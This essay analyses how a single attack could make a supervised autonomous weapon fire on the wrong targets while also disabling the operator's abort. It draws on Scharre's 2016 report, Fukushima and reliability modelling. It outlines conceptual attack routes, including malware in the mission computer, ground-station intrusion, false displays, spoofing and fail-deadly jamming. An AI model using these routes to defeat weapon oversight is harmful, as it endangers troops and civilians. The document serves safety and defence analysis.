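# When one attack makes weapons fire wrongly and stops operators from regaining control

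## What is a common-mode failure in a weapon system?

A common-mode failure occurs when a single event makes several seemingly independent parts of a system fail together. Safety engineers worry about these failures because one event can disable both a machine and its backup. In a weapon system, the backup is often an operator who watches the weapon and can halt it if it attacks the wrong target. The operator cannot do this if the event that causes the wrongful attack also removes the means of halting the weapon.

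Suppose an armed drone is hunting for enemy vehicles and choosing its own targets while an operator supervises it from a distant base. An enemy has planted malicious software in the drone's main computer, and the software makes the drone fire on friendly trucks. The operator sees this and sends an abort command, which reaches the drone. But the same corrupted computer has to carry out the command, so the drone keeps firing until it runs out of missiles.

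The example is imaginary, but it is based on a risk that Paul Scharre described in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre sets law and ethics aside and assumes a weapon that works properly most of the time. He asks how much harm it could do when it fails, and whether people could step in.

### Unintended engagements and three kinds of control

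The US military calls an attack on the wrong target an unintended engagement. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre quotes, defined it as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and included unacceptable collateral damage. The revised policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the mention of damage, so a missile fired at the wrong target would seem to count even if it misses. An operator has the same reason to intervene whether it hits or misses. The victims may be friendly troops, civilians, or genuine enemies struck during a crisis when nobody wanted to start a war.

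How an operator can intervene depends on the kind of control the weapon allows. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human has selected, and people often describe this as having a human "in the loop". The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, works this way. Its radars find and track the incoming round automatically, but an operator checks the target and presses a button before the weapon fires.

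A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can halt it. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have air and missile defences with such a mode, because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each shot. A fully autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets itself, but no human can intervene during the task. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for radars to dive into.

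A semi-autonomous weapon should not attack anything new unless it receives an operator's approval, while a supervised weapon carries on unless it receives an objection. This difference matters most here because an enemy who wants to misuse a semi-autonomous weapon must forge an approval or deceive the person who gives it, but can misuse a supervised weapon by corrupting its targeting and blocking the objection.

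The difference between supervised and full autonomy can also be just a communications link. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while its owner is out. If the owner can monitor and adjust it by phone, it is supervised. If the connection is cut, it becomes fully autonomous again, although the thermostat itself hasn't changed. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one "designed to" let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Under that wording, a weapon would still count as supervised even after an enemy had disabled its override.

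### Fukushima

Scharre takes the idea of a common-mode failure from the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011. A reactor still produces heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so electric pumps must keep water moving through it. The plant powered these pumps from the grid and had diesel generators in reserve.

The magnitude 9 earthquake cut the grid supply. The reactors shut down automatically and the generators started, as designed. According to a fact-finding mission by the IAEA (2011), the UN's nuclear agency, the first large tsunami wave reached the site about 46 minutes after the earthquake. It flooded the plant and left only one of 13 generators working. Scharre writes of 30-foot flood walls and waves above 40 feet, but the IAEA mission put the waves at over 14 metres (46 feet) and said the defences could withstand only 5.7 metres (19 feet).

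The plant could have coped with an earthquake, a loss of grid power or a smaller flood. It had generators in case the grid failed. But the earthquake that cut the grid power also caused the tsunami that flooded the generators, so the backup failed when the plant needed it.

The flood also knocked out all the instruments and controls at reactors 1 to 4. The operators had to work in the dark, with almost no way to tell what state the reactors were in and with damaged communications inside and outside the plant. This is relevant to weapons because a single event both caused the emergency and deprived people of what they needed to see it and respond to it.

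Investigators had to infer the common cause from the timing. *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*, an analysis by the plant's owner, TEPCO, notes that emergency power kept running after the main shock and then failed within a short interval. Nobody had recorded an aftershock at that moment, and the times matched the arrival of the wave. An investigation commission of Japan's parliament disputed this explanation only for one of the two emergency power systems at Unit 1, which failed a minute or two before the other. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later found it hard to believe that the earthquake had tripped that system's circuit breaker.

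Engineers distinguish common-mode failure from common-cause failure. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's dictionary, applies when items fail "in the same manner or mode" because of one event. Common-cause failure is the broader term, which an IAEA technical document defines as multiple failures from shared root causes. The drowned generators fit the strict definition. The drone in the example fits only the broader one, since the weapon fails by firing and the override fails by doing nothing. Scharre uses "common-mode" for both, and the difference does not affect his argument.

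The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience that common-cause failures, another name for common-mode failures, contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable because they can defeat redundancy. Redundancy is the spare capacity that engineers build in so that one breakdown does no harm. Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons had discussed the human in the loop as a form of redundancy. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that this may not be reliable, since operators often have a very incomplete picture of what the machine is doing.

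In one respect, the problem is worse for weapons than it was at Fukushima, where no one was trying to disable the generators. Scharre stresses that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while a military system has an adversary who searches for its weak points. An enemy who learns that the weapon and its override depend on the same part has a reason to attack it.

### Scharre's argument about physical access

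The supervised weapons Scharre knew of in 2016 were on crewed ships, on bases and in crewed ground vehicles, with their operators close by. He thinks this protected them because the crew's commands ran through wires and did not depend on radio, and because someone could physically disable a misbehaving weapon, whatever its software was doing.

When operators are away from the weapon, they have to send commands over a wireless link and cannot physically reach the weapon. They can control it only through software, which Scharre regards as an additional vulnerability. A common-mode failure, such as enemy hacking in Scharre's example, could then cause unintended engagements and also prevent the operators from retaking control.

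Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* had made a similar point in April 2015. It said software "kill switches" could help people keep control of an autonomous weapon, but only if the communications links held and the weapon still responded to software commands. Better radios can make the links more reliable, but they don't help if the weapon receives a command and fails to respond.

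In a brief passage, Scharre argues from the system's design that if one computer both directs the fire and executes the abort, whoever corrupts that computer can defeat both functions. The reasoning is hard to fault, but it does not establish how likely or how difficult such an attack is. Scharre cites no case in which the combined failure happened.

It may also make physical access sound safer than it is. Scharre notes elsewhere in the report that malicious software can enter a weapon during maintenance or on a USB drive, and a wire does not prevent that. The off switch would still work, but the crew must first realise that they need it, and a corrupted system might be showing them a false picture. Unlike a crew on the spot, who can look out of the window, a remote operator probably has only the screen to go by.

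Scharre was describing the weapons of 2016, and US policy has since made room for the arrangement that worried him. The 2023 directive exempts some supervised weapons from a special review by senior officials. These include weapons that defend a crewed base from elsewhere and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions cover only defence against materiel (equipment rather than people). They do not prove that anyone has fielded such a weapon, but they show that the Pentagon no longer assumes that a weapon will be in the same place as the people it protects.

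### The fire path and the stop path

Two routes run through any supervised weapon. The fire path is everything between a sensor reading and the release of a weapon. The stop path is everything an operator needs to notice a wrongful engagement and halt it: the display, the link, the command and the device that obeys. A shared element is any component, signal or supplier on which both paths depend. In a simplified version of the drone from the opening example, the parts are these:

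- The camera and other sensors supply the picture from which the software picks targets. The operator's screen shows the same picture, so the sensors are shared.
- The satellite-navigation receiver tells the software where the drone is, and it also places the drone on the operator's map. It is shared too.
- The main computer chooses the target and orders the release, and it must also act on the abort command. This is the shared element that fails in the example.
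- The radio link carries pictures to the operator and commands back. The drone can fire without it, so it belongs to the stop path alone.
- The operator's display and controls also belong to the stop path alone.
- The release mechanism lets the missile go, and it is also the device that an abort must keep shut. Both paths end there.

Some shared elements on this list are more dangerous than others. A navigation receiver that gives a false position may mislead both the software and the operator's map, but an operator who becomes suspicious can still send an abort that works. If the main computer is corrupt, a suspicious operator can't rely on the abort. A shared element may also be outside the drone. If one company writes both the targeting software and the software that handles the abort, an intruder at that company could reach both. The Department of Defense lists infiltration of the supply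 chain among the causes of weapon failure.

The stop path includes the display because operators have to notice a failure before they can stop it. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the light that should have revealed this also failed. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve. Their controls worked during that time, but they had no reason to use the right one.

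An enemy can interfere with these parts in several ways. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so that the receiver cannot pick it up. Spoofing sends false signals or data that a system accepts as real. Malware is software that someone plants in a computer to make it work against its owner. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy manipulates a weapon by exploiting its predictable behavior, without breaking into it. This could cause an unintended engagement, but it would normally leave the override intact.

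### Failures that look similar

Many weapon failures involve only one of the two paths. If a fault makes a weapon pick the wrong target but the crew can still shut it down, the fire path has failed and the stop path still works. People may die before the crew shuts it down, but the damage potential, the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it, is much smaller than if both paths had failed. Scharre thinks a working stop path limited the losses in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and the battery crews quickly regained control.

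The reverse case is a weapon that loses contact with its operators and hurts nobody. If an enemy jams a drone's radio and the drone flies home or holds its fire, the mission fails and the operators can no longer command the drone to stop, but it does not attack anyone. Scharre credits John Borrie of UNIDIR with comparing a weapon that no longer responds to commands to a "mad guard dog", because friendly forces have to keep clear of it whether or not it ever attacks them. If a targeting fault happens by coincidence while the radio is down, the outcome may be as bad as in the earlier drone example, but it is not a common-mode failure, because no single event caused both the fault and the loss of contact.

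The combined failure is most similar to a full takeover, in which the enemy commands the weapon and decides what it attacks. But an attack can cause the combined failure just by making the targeting go wrong and stopping the abort from working, even if the enemy does not steer the drone, see through its camera or know which trucks it will hit. Defense One's article suggests that autonomy makes the two more alike. To seize a remotely piloted aircraft, an adversary would have to replicate its controls and fly it. With a more autonomous aircraft, the adversary would only have to alter its high-level instructions, and the aircraft would carry them out.

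## How much protection does an override give if one attack can defeat it?

An override gives much less protection than its test results suggest if one attack can both start the firing and disable the override. In an example with invented numbers, a supervised drone begins a wrongful engagement in 1 of every 1,000 missions, and its override fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, we can multiply these rates and expect a wrongful engagement that nobody can halt in 1 of every 100,000 missions.

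Now suppose that in 1 of 10,000 missions an enemy carries out an attack that makes the drone fire wrongly and also defeats the override. Over 100,000 missions, ordinary faults cause about 100 wrongful engagements, and the override fails in 1 of them. The attack causes 10 more, and the override fails in all 10. The override therefore fails to stop about 11 wrongful engagements in 100,000 missions, eleven times the analyst's figure. It still stops 99 in 100 of those caused by ordinary faults, but it fails in 11 of all 110, or 1 in 10.

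The analyst used the override's failure rate during ordinary faults, but should have used its failure rate when the drone is already attacking the wrong target, for whatever reason.

This changes which improvements are worth making. An override that is ten times more reliable against ordinary faults lowers the total only to about 10.1, because it doesn't stop any of the 10 attacks. A separate stop path that still halts the drone in 95% of such attacks lowers the total to about 1.5, even if it is no better than the old override against ordinary faults.

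Even a probability of 11 in 100,000 can mean many failures when a weapon has millions of chances to fail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries may have had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target. At 1 in 10,000, that would mean hundreds of mistakes. Such a low probability may still sound reassuring. Scharre imagines officials who hear that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces and reasonably conclude that it is fairly safe.

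### The beta-factor model

Engineers who design backups for nuclear plants and oil platforms face the same problem with accidents. In *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, Apostolakis (1975) calculated how a shock that disables several components at once affects redundant systems in general. His method could reproduce earlier results for a typical nuclear plant's protection system, which was orders of magnitude more likely to fail than it would be from chance failures alone.

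The beta-factor model is a simple and widely used way to allow for this. Engineers usually trace it to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The model takes a component's failure rate, written λ (lambda), and splits it in two:

- independent failures: (1 − β)λ
- common-cause failures: βλ

Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. Suppose a pipe has two identical shutdown valves, and each fails to close 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if β is 10%, a shared cause disables both valves 1 time in 1,000. Including the times when both fail from separate causes, the total is about 11 in 10,000. A third identical valve would hardly help, because in the simplest version of the model the shared cause disables every copy.

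β is difficult to estimate. One method is to count past common-cause failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, searched about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for similar components that had failed from the same root cause within a short time. They proposed β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, β rose from 5% to 12%, which in the two-valve example would raise the chance of losing both from about 6 to about 13 in 10,000. However, the counts were small and varied widely between installations, from no common-cause failures in certain kinds of equipment to a great many.

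The other method uses a checklist. Engineers start with a typical β and adjust it for a particular plant by asking what its components have in common and what would keep them from failing together. If the same technician calibrates every sensor on a tank, for example, one mistake could make them all wrong. Sensors of different types, or in different places, may justify a lower β. The checklists that Hauge and colleagues drew up cover design, the physical environment, and operation and maintenance.

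Their report also describes a case closer to the drone. During a fire, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. This looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that one hydraulic unit powered all the valves, and that an overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say that engineers should ideally model such a shared component as a separate source of failure. The drone's main computer is also a shared component. If engineers know that both the fire path and the stop path run through it, they should estimate how often the computer itself fails or is compromised by an attack, instead of including that risk in a general β.

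Another reason to be careful about borrowing β from valves is that the popular common-cause models apply only to identical redundant components and ignore the defences of a particular system, as O’Connor and Mosleh point out in *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent*. A targeting program and an abort command do different jobs. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to digital control systems by looking for the features that make redundant programs fail together. Experiments have shown that even programs written by separate teams can share faults. But the adapted method is still about redundant software, so it has the same limitation when applied to a weapon and its override.

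### Attackers choose when to strike

Counting past failures predicts valve failures reasonably well but attacks much less well, because an enemy can hold an attack back for years and use it on the first day of a war. The drone's 1 in 10,000 chance might then be zero on every peacetime mission and close to 100% on the missions that matter most.

Brown and Cox (2011) make this objection in detail in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They criticise methods that the US Department of Homeland Security adopted from reactor safety. Its analysts multiplied the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed and the harm it would do. Brown and Cox note that this formula leaves out dependencies between the three factors, which is the same mistake as multiplying the drone's two failure rates.

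They also argue that the probabilities depend on what the attacker decides. An attacker might wait until the chance of success passes some threshold. The higher the threshold, the less often the attacker strikes and the more likely each strike is to succeed. Even a defender who has measured the system's weaknesses perfectly may therefore not know how often attacks will succeed, because that depends on how long the attacker is prepared to wait.

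In another of their examples, an attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender has enough money to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. Under a conventional analysis, the defender expects plan B and spends all the money on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the money saves 576,000. The defender estimated each plan's chances correctly but didn't account for what the attacker could learn before choosing. An enemy who captures a drone could similarly study its override.

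*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), the paper that provoked this criticism, defends using probabilities. It treats the probability of an attack as a degree of belief, which does not have to be a stable frequency. Analysts form that belief in light of the current defences and revise it when those defences change. Ezell and colleagues accept that experts struggle to give absolute figures, but think they can more easily say which of two attacks is likelier.

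They also argue that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them later asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they would have discovered if they had used numbers in the first place.

This is a good answer to the objection that an attack has no probability because it has no stable frequency. It is less convincing against the objection that the attacker may know more than the defender. Ezell and colleagues themselves say it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a new defence and changed plans because of it.

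Other analysts try to include the attacker's reaction in the calculation. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, start from an asset's weaknesses and allow for attackers shifting to other targets as its defences improve. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, favours a two-stage calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence based on those responses. Both approaches still require the defender to guess what the attacker wants and can do.

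Brown and Cox prefer to look for decisions that hold up across every probability the defender cannot rule out. This approach works well for the drone. The table shows roughly how many engagements per 100,000 missions nobody can halt, using the same invented numbers as before and changing only how often the attack happens.

| Chance of attack per mission | Original design | Override ten times more reliable | Separate stop path |
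|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 10.1 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 51 |

The more reliable override is a better choice than the separate stop path only if attacks occur in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 missions. A military that expects to fight a capable enemy can probably choose between them without knowing the exact attack rate. In the worst case, where the enemy is certain to attack, the original design and the more reliable override fail every time, while the separate stop path fails 1 time in 20.

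The same objection applies to the 95% survival rate, though. An enemy who learns that the drone has a separate stop path will look for an attack that defeats that too. The figure is probably easier to trust if the stop path relies on a physical interlock, which prevents firing unless a set condition is met, rather than on more software.

### Damage potential

Because nobody can be sure of preventing the combined failure, it also matters how much harm the weapon could do afterwards. Scharre says that a weapon's damage potential depends on several things:

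- its inherent hazard, which includes how powerful its munitions are and what sort of targets it attacks
- the time between the failure and any correction
- the speed at which it engages targets
- the amount of ammunition it carries
- the area it can reach

An override affects only the time before correction. If an attack defeats the override, the other variables have to limit the damage.

Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that hunt radars. He supposes that all four could use the same sensor and targeting software, and that the software begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

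The HARM is an American missile that homes in on a radar and flies for only about four and a half minutes. Its operator has to launch it at a known or likely target, so it can hit the wrong thing only if something unsuitable is in its narrow field of view during the flight. If it does hit the wrong thing, the operator can stop firing more of them.

The Harpy can also destroy only one target, but its flight of more than two and a half hours gives it far more time and space to find a wrong one. Its operators need to know only the general area where enemy radars might be. They can stop launching Harpies once they see a problem, but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

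The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. The semi-autonomous drone searches a wide area but sends each target to a human for approval. If one missile goes astray, the human can refuse to approve another. The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it had no missiles left. Scharre suggests it might stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours and travel thousands of miles.

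A supervised drone would normally fall between these two, depending on how quickly its operators could react. But if an attack corrupts the targeting and defeats the override, the drone could do as much damage as the fully autonomous one. When planning, a military should therefore judge a supervised drone by what it could do with nobody in control, unless it has good reason to think the override would still work during such an attack.

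Even a single wrongful shot from a recoverable drone might start a war, because the drone could patrol during a crisis before any fighting has begun. Scharre points out that launching a Harpy, by contrast, already amounts to a decision to use force, since nobody can get it back.

In another invented example, an attack affects a fleet of 50 drones, each with 6 munitions, and every drone fires one wrongful shot every 30 seconds. Unless the operators halt the fleet, it fires all 300 munitions within three minutes. If they use a working override after one minute, the drones have already fired 100 wrongful shots, and the override prevents the other 200. An override that takes longer than three minutes prevents none.

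The average number of wrongful shots per mission doesn't show how many could happen at once. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance per mission of suffering the attack and firing all its munitions. If the attacks strike drones one at a time, each incident involves 6 wrongful shots. If they always strike the whole fleet together, there are far fewer incidents, but each involves 300. The average is the same in both cases, but an army could survive many 6-shot incidents and might lose a battle because of a single 300-shot incident.

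Loading fewer munitions would limit the damage even if the override failed, because malicious software cannot add munitions to a drone in flight. With 2 on each drone, the fleet could fire at most 100 wrongful shots, the same number as if operators halted the fully armed fleet after a minute. But the fleet would also have only a third as many munitions to use against the enemy.

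## How can one attack start the firing and shut the operators out?

One attack can do both if it reaches something that the fire path and the stop path share, or if cutting off the operators itself makes the weapon fire. Following the armed drone from the opening example through a single engagement shows where this could happen.

### From the camera to the missile

Software searches the images from the drone's camera for vehicles. When it finds the same shape in one image after another, it joins the sightings into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and speed. Identification software compares the object with the enemy vehicles it has on file and checks its position against a list of friendly forces. If that software classifies the object as an enemy truck, the fire-control software checks that the mission's rules allow an attack at that place and time, chooses a missile and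 orders the release. The release mechanism then lets the missile go.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, divides an engagement into 11 phases, from searching for a target to assessing the damage. Each phase relies on what the previous one passed on. For example, the fire-control software receives a track labelled "enemy" and doesn't observe the target itself. If the label is wrong, the software can work correctly and still send a missile into a friendly convoy. An attacker who corrupts one phase can therefore cause a wrongful firing without tampering with the rest of the fire path.

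The stop path begins with the status display. The operator sees the drone lining up on friendly trucks, realises that this is a mistake and presses the abort button. The ground station turns this into a coded command, and the radio link carries it to the drone. The drone then has to authenticate the command by checking that it came from its own side. Without this check, any enemy with a suitable transmitter could switch the drone off. The command reaches the device that blocks the release only after passing the check.

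The display, the operator, the command, the link, the authentication and the blocking device all have to work. If each works 99 times in 100 and they fail independently, the whole path works only about 94 times in 100. An attacker can target the weakest of the six.

### What the two paths share

In the simplified drone, only the stop path used the radio link and the ground controls. In a real system, both paths would probably use them, since the station that sends the abort may also load the mission, and the link may carry new orders during the flight. The table shows what each path might need from the elements they share.

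| Shared element | Use in the fire path | Use in the stop path |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | Identifies the target and orders the release | Carries out the abort |
| Ground station | Loads the search area, target types and friendly positions | Shows what the drone is doing and sends the abort |
| Data link | Brings new orders and updated friendly positions | Carries pictures to the operator and the abort to the drone |
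| Cryptographic keys | Show that orders are genuine | Show that the abort is genuine |
| Navigation and time signals | Locate the drone and its targets | Place the drone on the operator's map and help to date commands |
| Update and maintenance channels | Install the targeting software | Install the software that handles the abort |
| Suppliers | Provide sensors, computers and targeting code | Provide radios, displays and abort code |

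Cryptographic keys protect the stop path but can also block it. If the keys on the drone no longer match those at the station, the drone will reject a genuine abort as a forgery. A system may also refuse commands with an old time stamp, so that an enemy cannot record one and send it again later. If the drone's clock is wrong, it may reject a new abort as an old one.

An accident shows how widely the effects of one bad input can spread. Scharre repeats a retired general's account of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had attacked them, and they didn't fire at anything. Testing had missed the fault, even though the engineers presumably all knew about the date line.

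### Attacks that get into the software

An attacker has five main ways to cause both failures at once. Three of them normally require getting into military software, either to compromise the onboard controller, to compromise the ground station or to falsify the operator's display. The other two need only radio signals.

In the opening example, the onboard controller is compromised, and altered software in the mission computer both picks the wrong target and blocks the abort command. The software might also send the operator a false report that the drone has complied. The attacker needs a way to install software on the drone, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance computer, and must understand the system well enough to make changes that pass testing. But the attacker doesn't need to contact the drone during its flight, because the malware can activate at a preset date or place.

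Removing the radio would therefore not solve the problem. Scharre considers whether a military might deliberately cut the link to its weapons to keep hackers out. He calls this "a strange choice", since it closes one way in, leaves others open and gives up any chance of regaining control.

*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains why operators might not notice such a compromise. Computers inside other equipment rarely receive automatic security updates and may get little human attention. If the operators are far away, they may take longer to realise that an enemy controls the weapon. They may also be unable to fix the problem without reaching a physical off-switch, and they probably can't trust a compromised computer to reinstall its own software.

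Being close to the machine helps an operator only if the controls bypass the corrupted software. Scharre mentions two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering, transmission and brakes of certain cars on the road. The driver of such a car can easily reach the brake pedal, but pressing it may not stop the car.

An attacker who compromises the ground station or the command network can misdirect a properly working drone and shut out its operators without changing any software on the drone. The intruder might remove a friendly convoy from the list of protected positions, and the drone would then attack it while following apparently genuine orders. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the intruder could instead forge the operator's approval. To stop the operators from intervening, the intruder could disable their consoles, much as hackers locked Ukrainian grid operators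 out of theirs in 2015. Alternatively, the intruder could change the keys so that the drone rejects the operators' commands. The attacker must already be inside a military network with the privileges of an operator or a mission planner.

Authentication does little against this attack, because the false orders come from the right station with the right keys. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a weapon can verify that a request to transfer command comes from an authorised human operator. A key stored in the ground station shows which machine sent the request, but not who was using it.

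Soldiers have some protection against this kind of attack that a drone lacks. Scharre points out that they could dismiss a radio order to attack friendly forces as a clumsy enemy trick, or recognise the target coordinates as those of their own base. Engineers could program a similar check into the drone, but it would depend on the position data that the intruder has changed.

A false display can stop the operator from intervening even if the abort button works. The attacker alters data that feeds both the targeting software and the operator's map, so friendly trucks appear as enemy trucks in both. The drone attacks them, and the operator sees what looks like a successful mission. The Stuxnet malware similarly hid its sabotage of Iranian centrifuges behind normal readings. The attacker must already have access to the common source of the data, or to the targeting software and the display separately,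 and must know what the operator expects to see.

Operators can fail to understand what is happening even when nobody is deceiving them. At Three Mile Island, a repair tag covered the light showing that a valve was closed, and the operators took eight minutes to find out. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators could not tell which instruments to trust. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, which a remote operator would not, but they and mission control still needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings.

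A false picture can also lead the crew to start the engagement themselves. In April 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. According to Scharre, the operator brought the battery to "ready" without realising, or remembering, that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. Its missile killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Lewis (2018) writes in *AI and Autonomy in War* that the system instead mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that the operator approved the shot despite having information that it was not one. Both accounts describe an accident, but either would encourage an attacker, because the crew's own action released the missile.

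The deception may fail if the operator knows something the attacker cannot falsify. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A drone operator might likewise learn the truth from a convoy that radios for help. But the convoy will probably call only after the first missile hits, and the attacker needs to deceive the operator only until the drone has fired the rest.

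### Attacks that need only radio signals

Jamming alone does not usually cause both failures at once, but it can if losing the link changes what the drone is allowed to attack.

Scharre calls a weapon "fail-deadly" if it attacks new targets on its own after losing contact. A military might choose this setting so that an enemy could not stop its drones just by jamming them. Suppose a drone normally needs an operator's approval before each shot. Jamming the link would then make the drone attack without approval and also prevent the operator from calling off the attacks. In a crisis, even attacks on genuine enemies may be unintended engagements.

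To attack a drone with this setting, the attacker needs a transmitter that can overpower its link, but doesn't need stolen keys or any knowledge of the drone's software. Armies jam enemy radios for ordinary military reasons, so one could trigger this failure unintentionally, without knowing that the drone would respond by choosing its own targets.

Jam-resistant radios and stricter drone settings make such an attack harder. Scharre expects capable militaries to have radios that resist jamming over short distances, so an operator in a nearby vehicle might stay in contact. A military could also choose the milder "fail-dangerous" setting, under which a drone that loses contact attacks only targets people have already approved but may use force to defend itself. Jamming could then cause a new engagement only if the drone's software also detected an attack, correctly or not.

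In the last route, the attacker uses false position or identity data to cause the targeting error and jamming to keep the operator from intervening. False navigation signals might make the drone miscalculate its position and place a road full of friendly trucks inside the area it may attack. Or a false identity signal might make the trucks look hostile. The attacker needs transmitters within range and signals that the drone's receivers will accept. The jamming and the false data must both take effect while friendly forces are within the drone's reach, and the drone must be one that keeps attacking without contact with its operator.

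This is a common-mode failure only if we count the whole coordinated attack as one event. In principle, a false time signal alone could both upset the drone's navigation and make the drone reject a new abort command as out of date.

Some weapons already use data about friendly positions to decide where not to shoot. The C-RAM system, for example, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft. If the data were wrong, the sector would presumably be in the wrong place. C-RAM's operators provide a second check, which a jammed drone that chose its own targets would not have.

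An enemy may not have to falsify the identity data. Scharre quotes a Pentagon advisory board's finding that the system for identifying friendly aircraft to Patriot batteries "performed very poorly" in 2003. The board said many training exercises had already revealed the problem.

A drone that holds its fire whenever it loses contact would resist both jamming attacks. This precaution does much less against an intrusion into the software, because the link might never fail, and even if it did, altered software could bypass the instruction to stop.

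### When a working abort comes too late

On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a suspected radar site in Serbia. An officer on the aircraft steered it using video from a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer announced a change of course and steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away.

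This stop path worked, but the crew used nine of the last 12 seconds to recognise the problem and decide what to do. If the link had added three seconds of delay, the decision would have come too late.

An attacker may therefore only have to slow the stop path, perhaps with interference or a confusing alarm. In the earlier example of 50 drones, an override that took longer than three minutes achieved nothing. Investigators might later test every part of the stop path and find that each one works.

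Operators may also notice a fault quickly but fail to understand it in time. Within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognised that they had lost their airspeed readings. But they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing until it was too late to avoid a crash that killed all 228 people on board. A drone operator might likewise see at once that something is wrong but spend the next minute trying the wrong remedy.

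Militaries automate weapons partly for speed, so they can't easily fix this by slowing everything down. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a machine's speed justifies the risk of its mistakes, whether human oversight would slow it down, and whether there are enough operators for the number of weapons. One person supervising ten drones may be looking at the wrong one when the first missile launches.

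Stock markets have faced a similar problem. In May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, and automated trading at least worsened the fall. People were supervising the market in principle, but the algorithms traded too fast for them to react. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too quickly. Scharre notes that wars have no regulator who can call a halt, so militaries would have to build such limits into their own weapons.

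### Do these attacks demand too much?

A sceptic could reply that an attacker needs a lot to go right, including access to well-guarded software or a transmitter in the right place, and friendly forces near the drone at the right moment. Lewis offers some support for this view in a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He examines common fears about military AI and autonomy and concludes that the feared problems pose little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire.

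Lewis worries that the debate about autonomous weapons may be looking for danger in the wrong place, and compares it to safety policy at the oil company BP. When Tony Hayward became head of BP in 2007, he promised to make safety his top priority, and one of his new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

He argues in part that a weapon always operates within a larger military process. Commanders decide where to send it, and rules of engagement limit what it may attack. In Afghanistan, the international force reduced the civilian casualties it caused partly by moving critical tasks to an earlier stage, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

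If commanders send a drone only where there are no friendly troops or civilians within range, it can't hit any of them, whatever happens to its software. But the protection has to be physical, such as distance or a small fuel tank, because an intruder could move a boundary that exists only on the drone's digital map.

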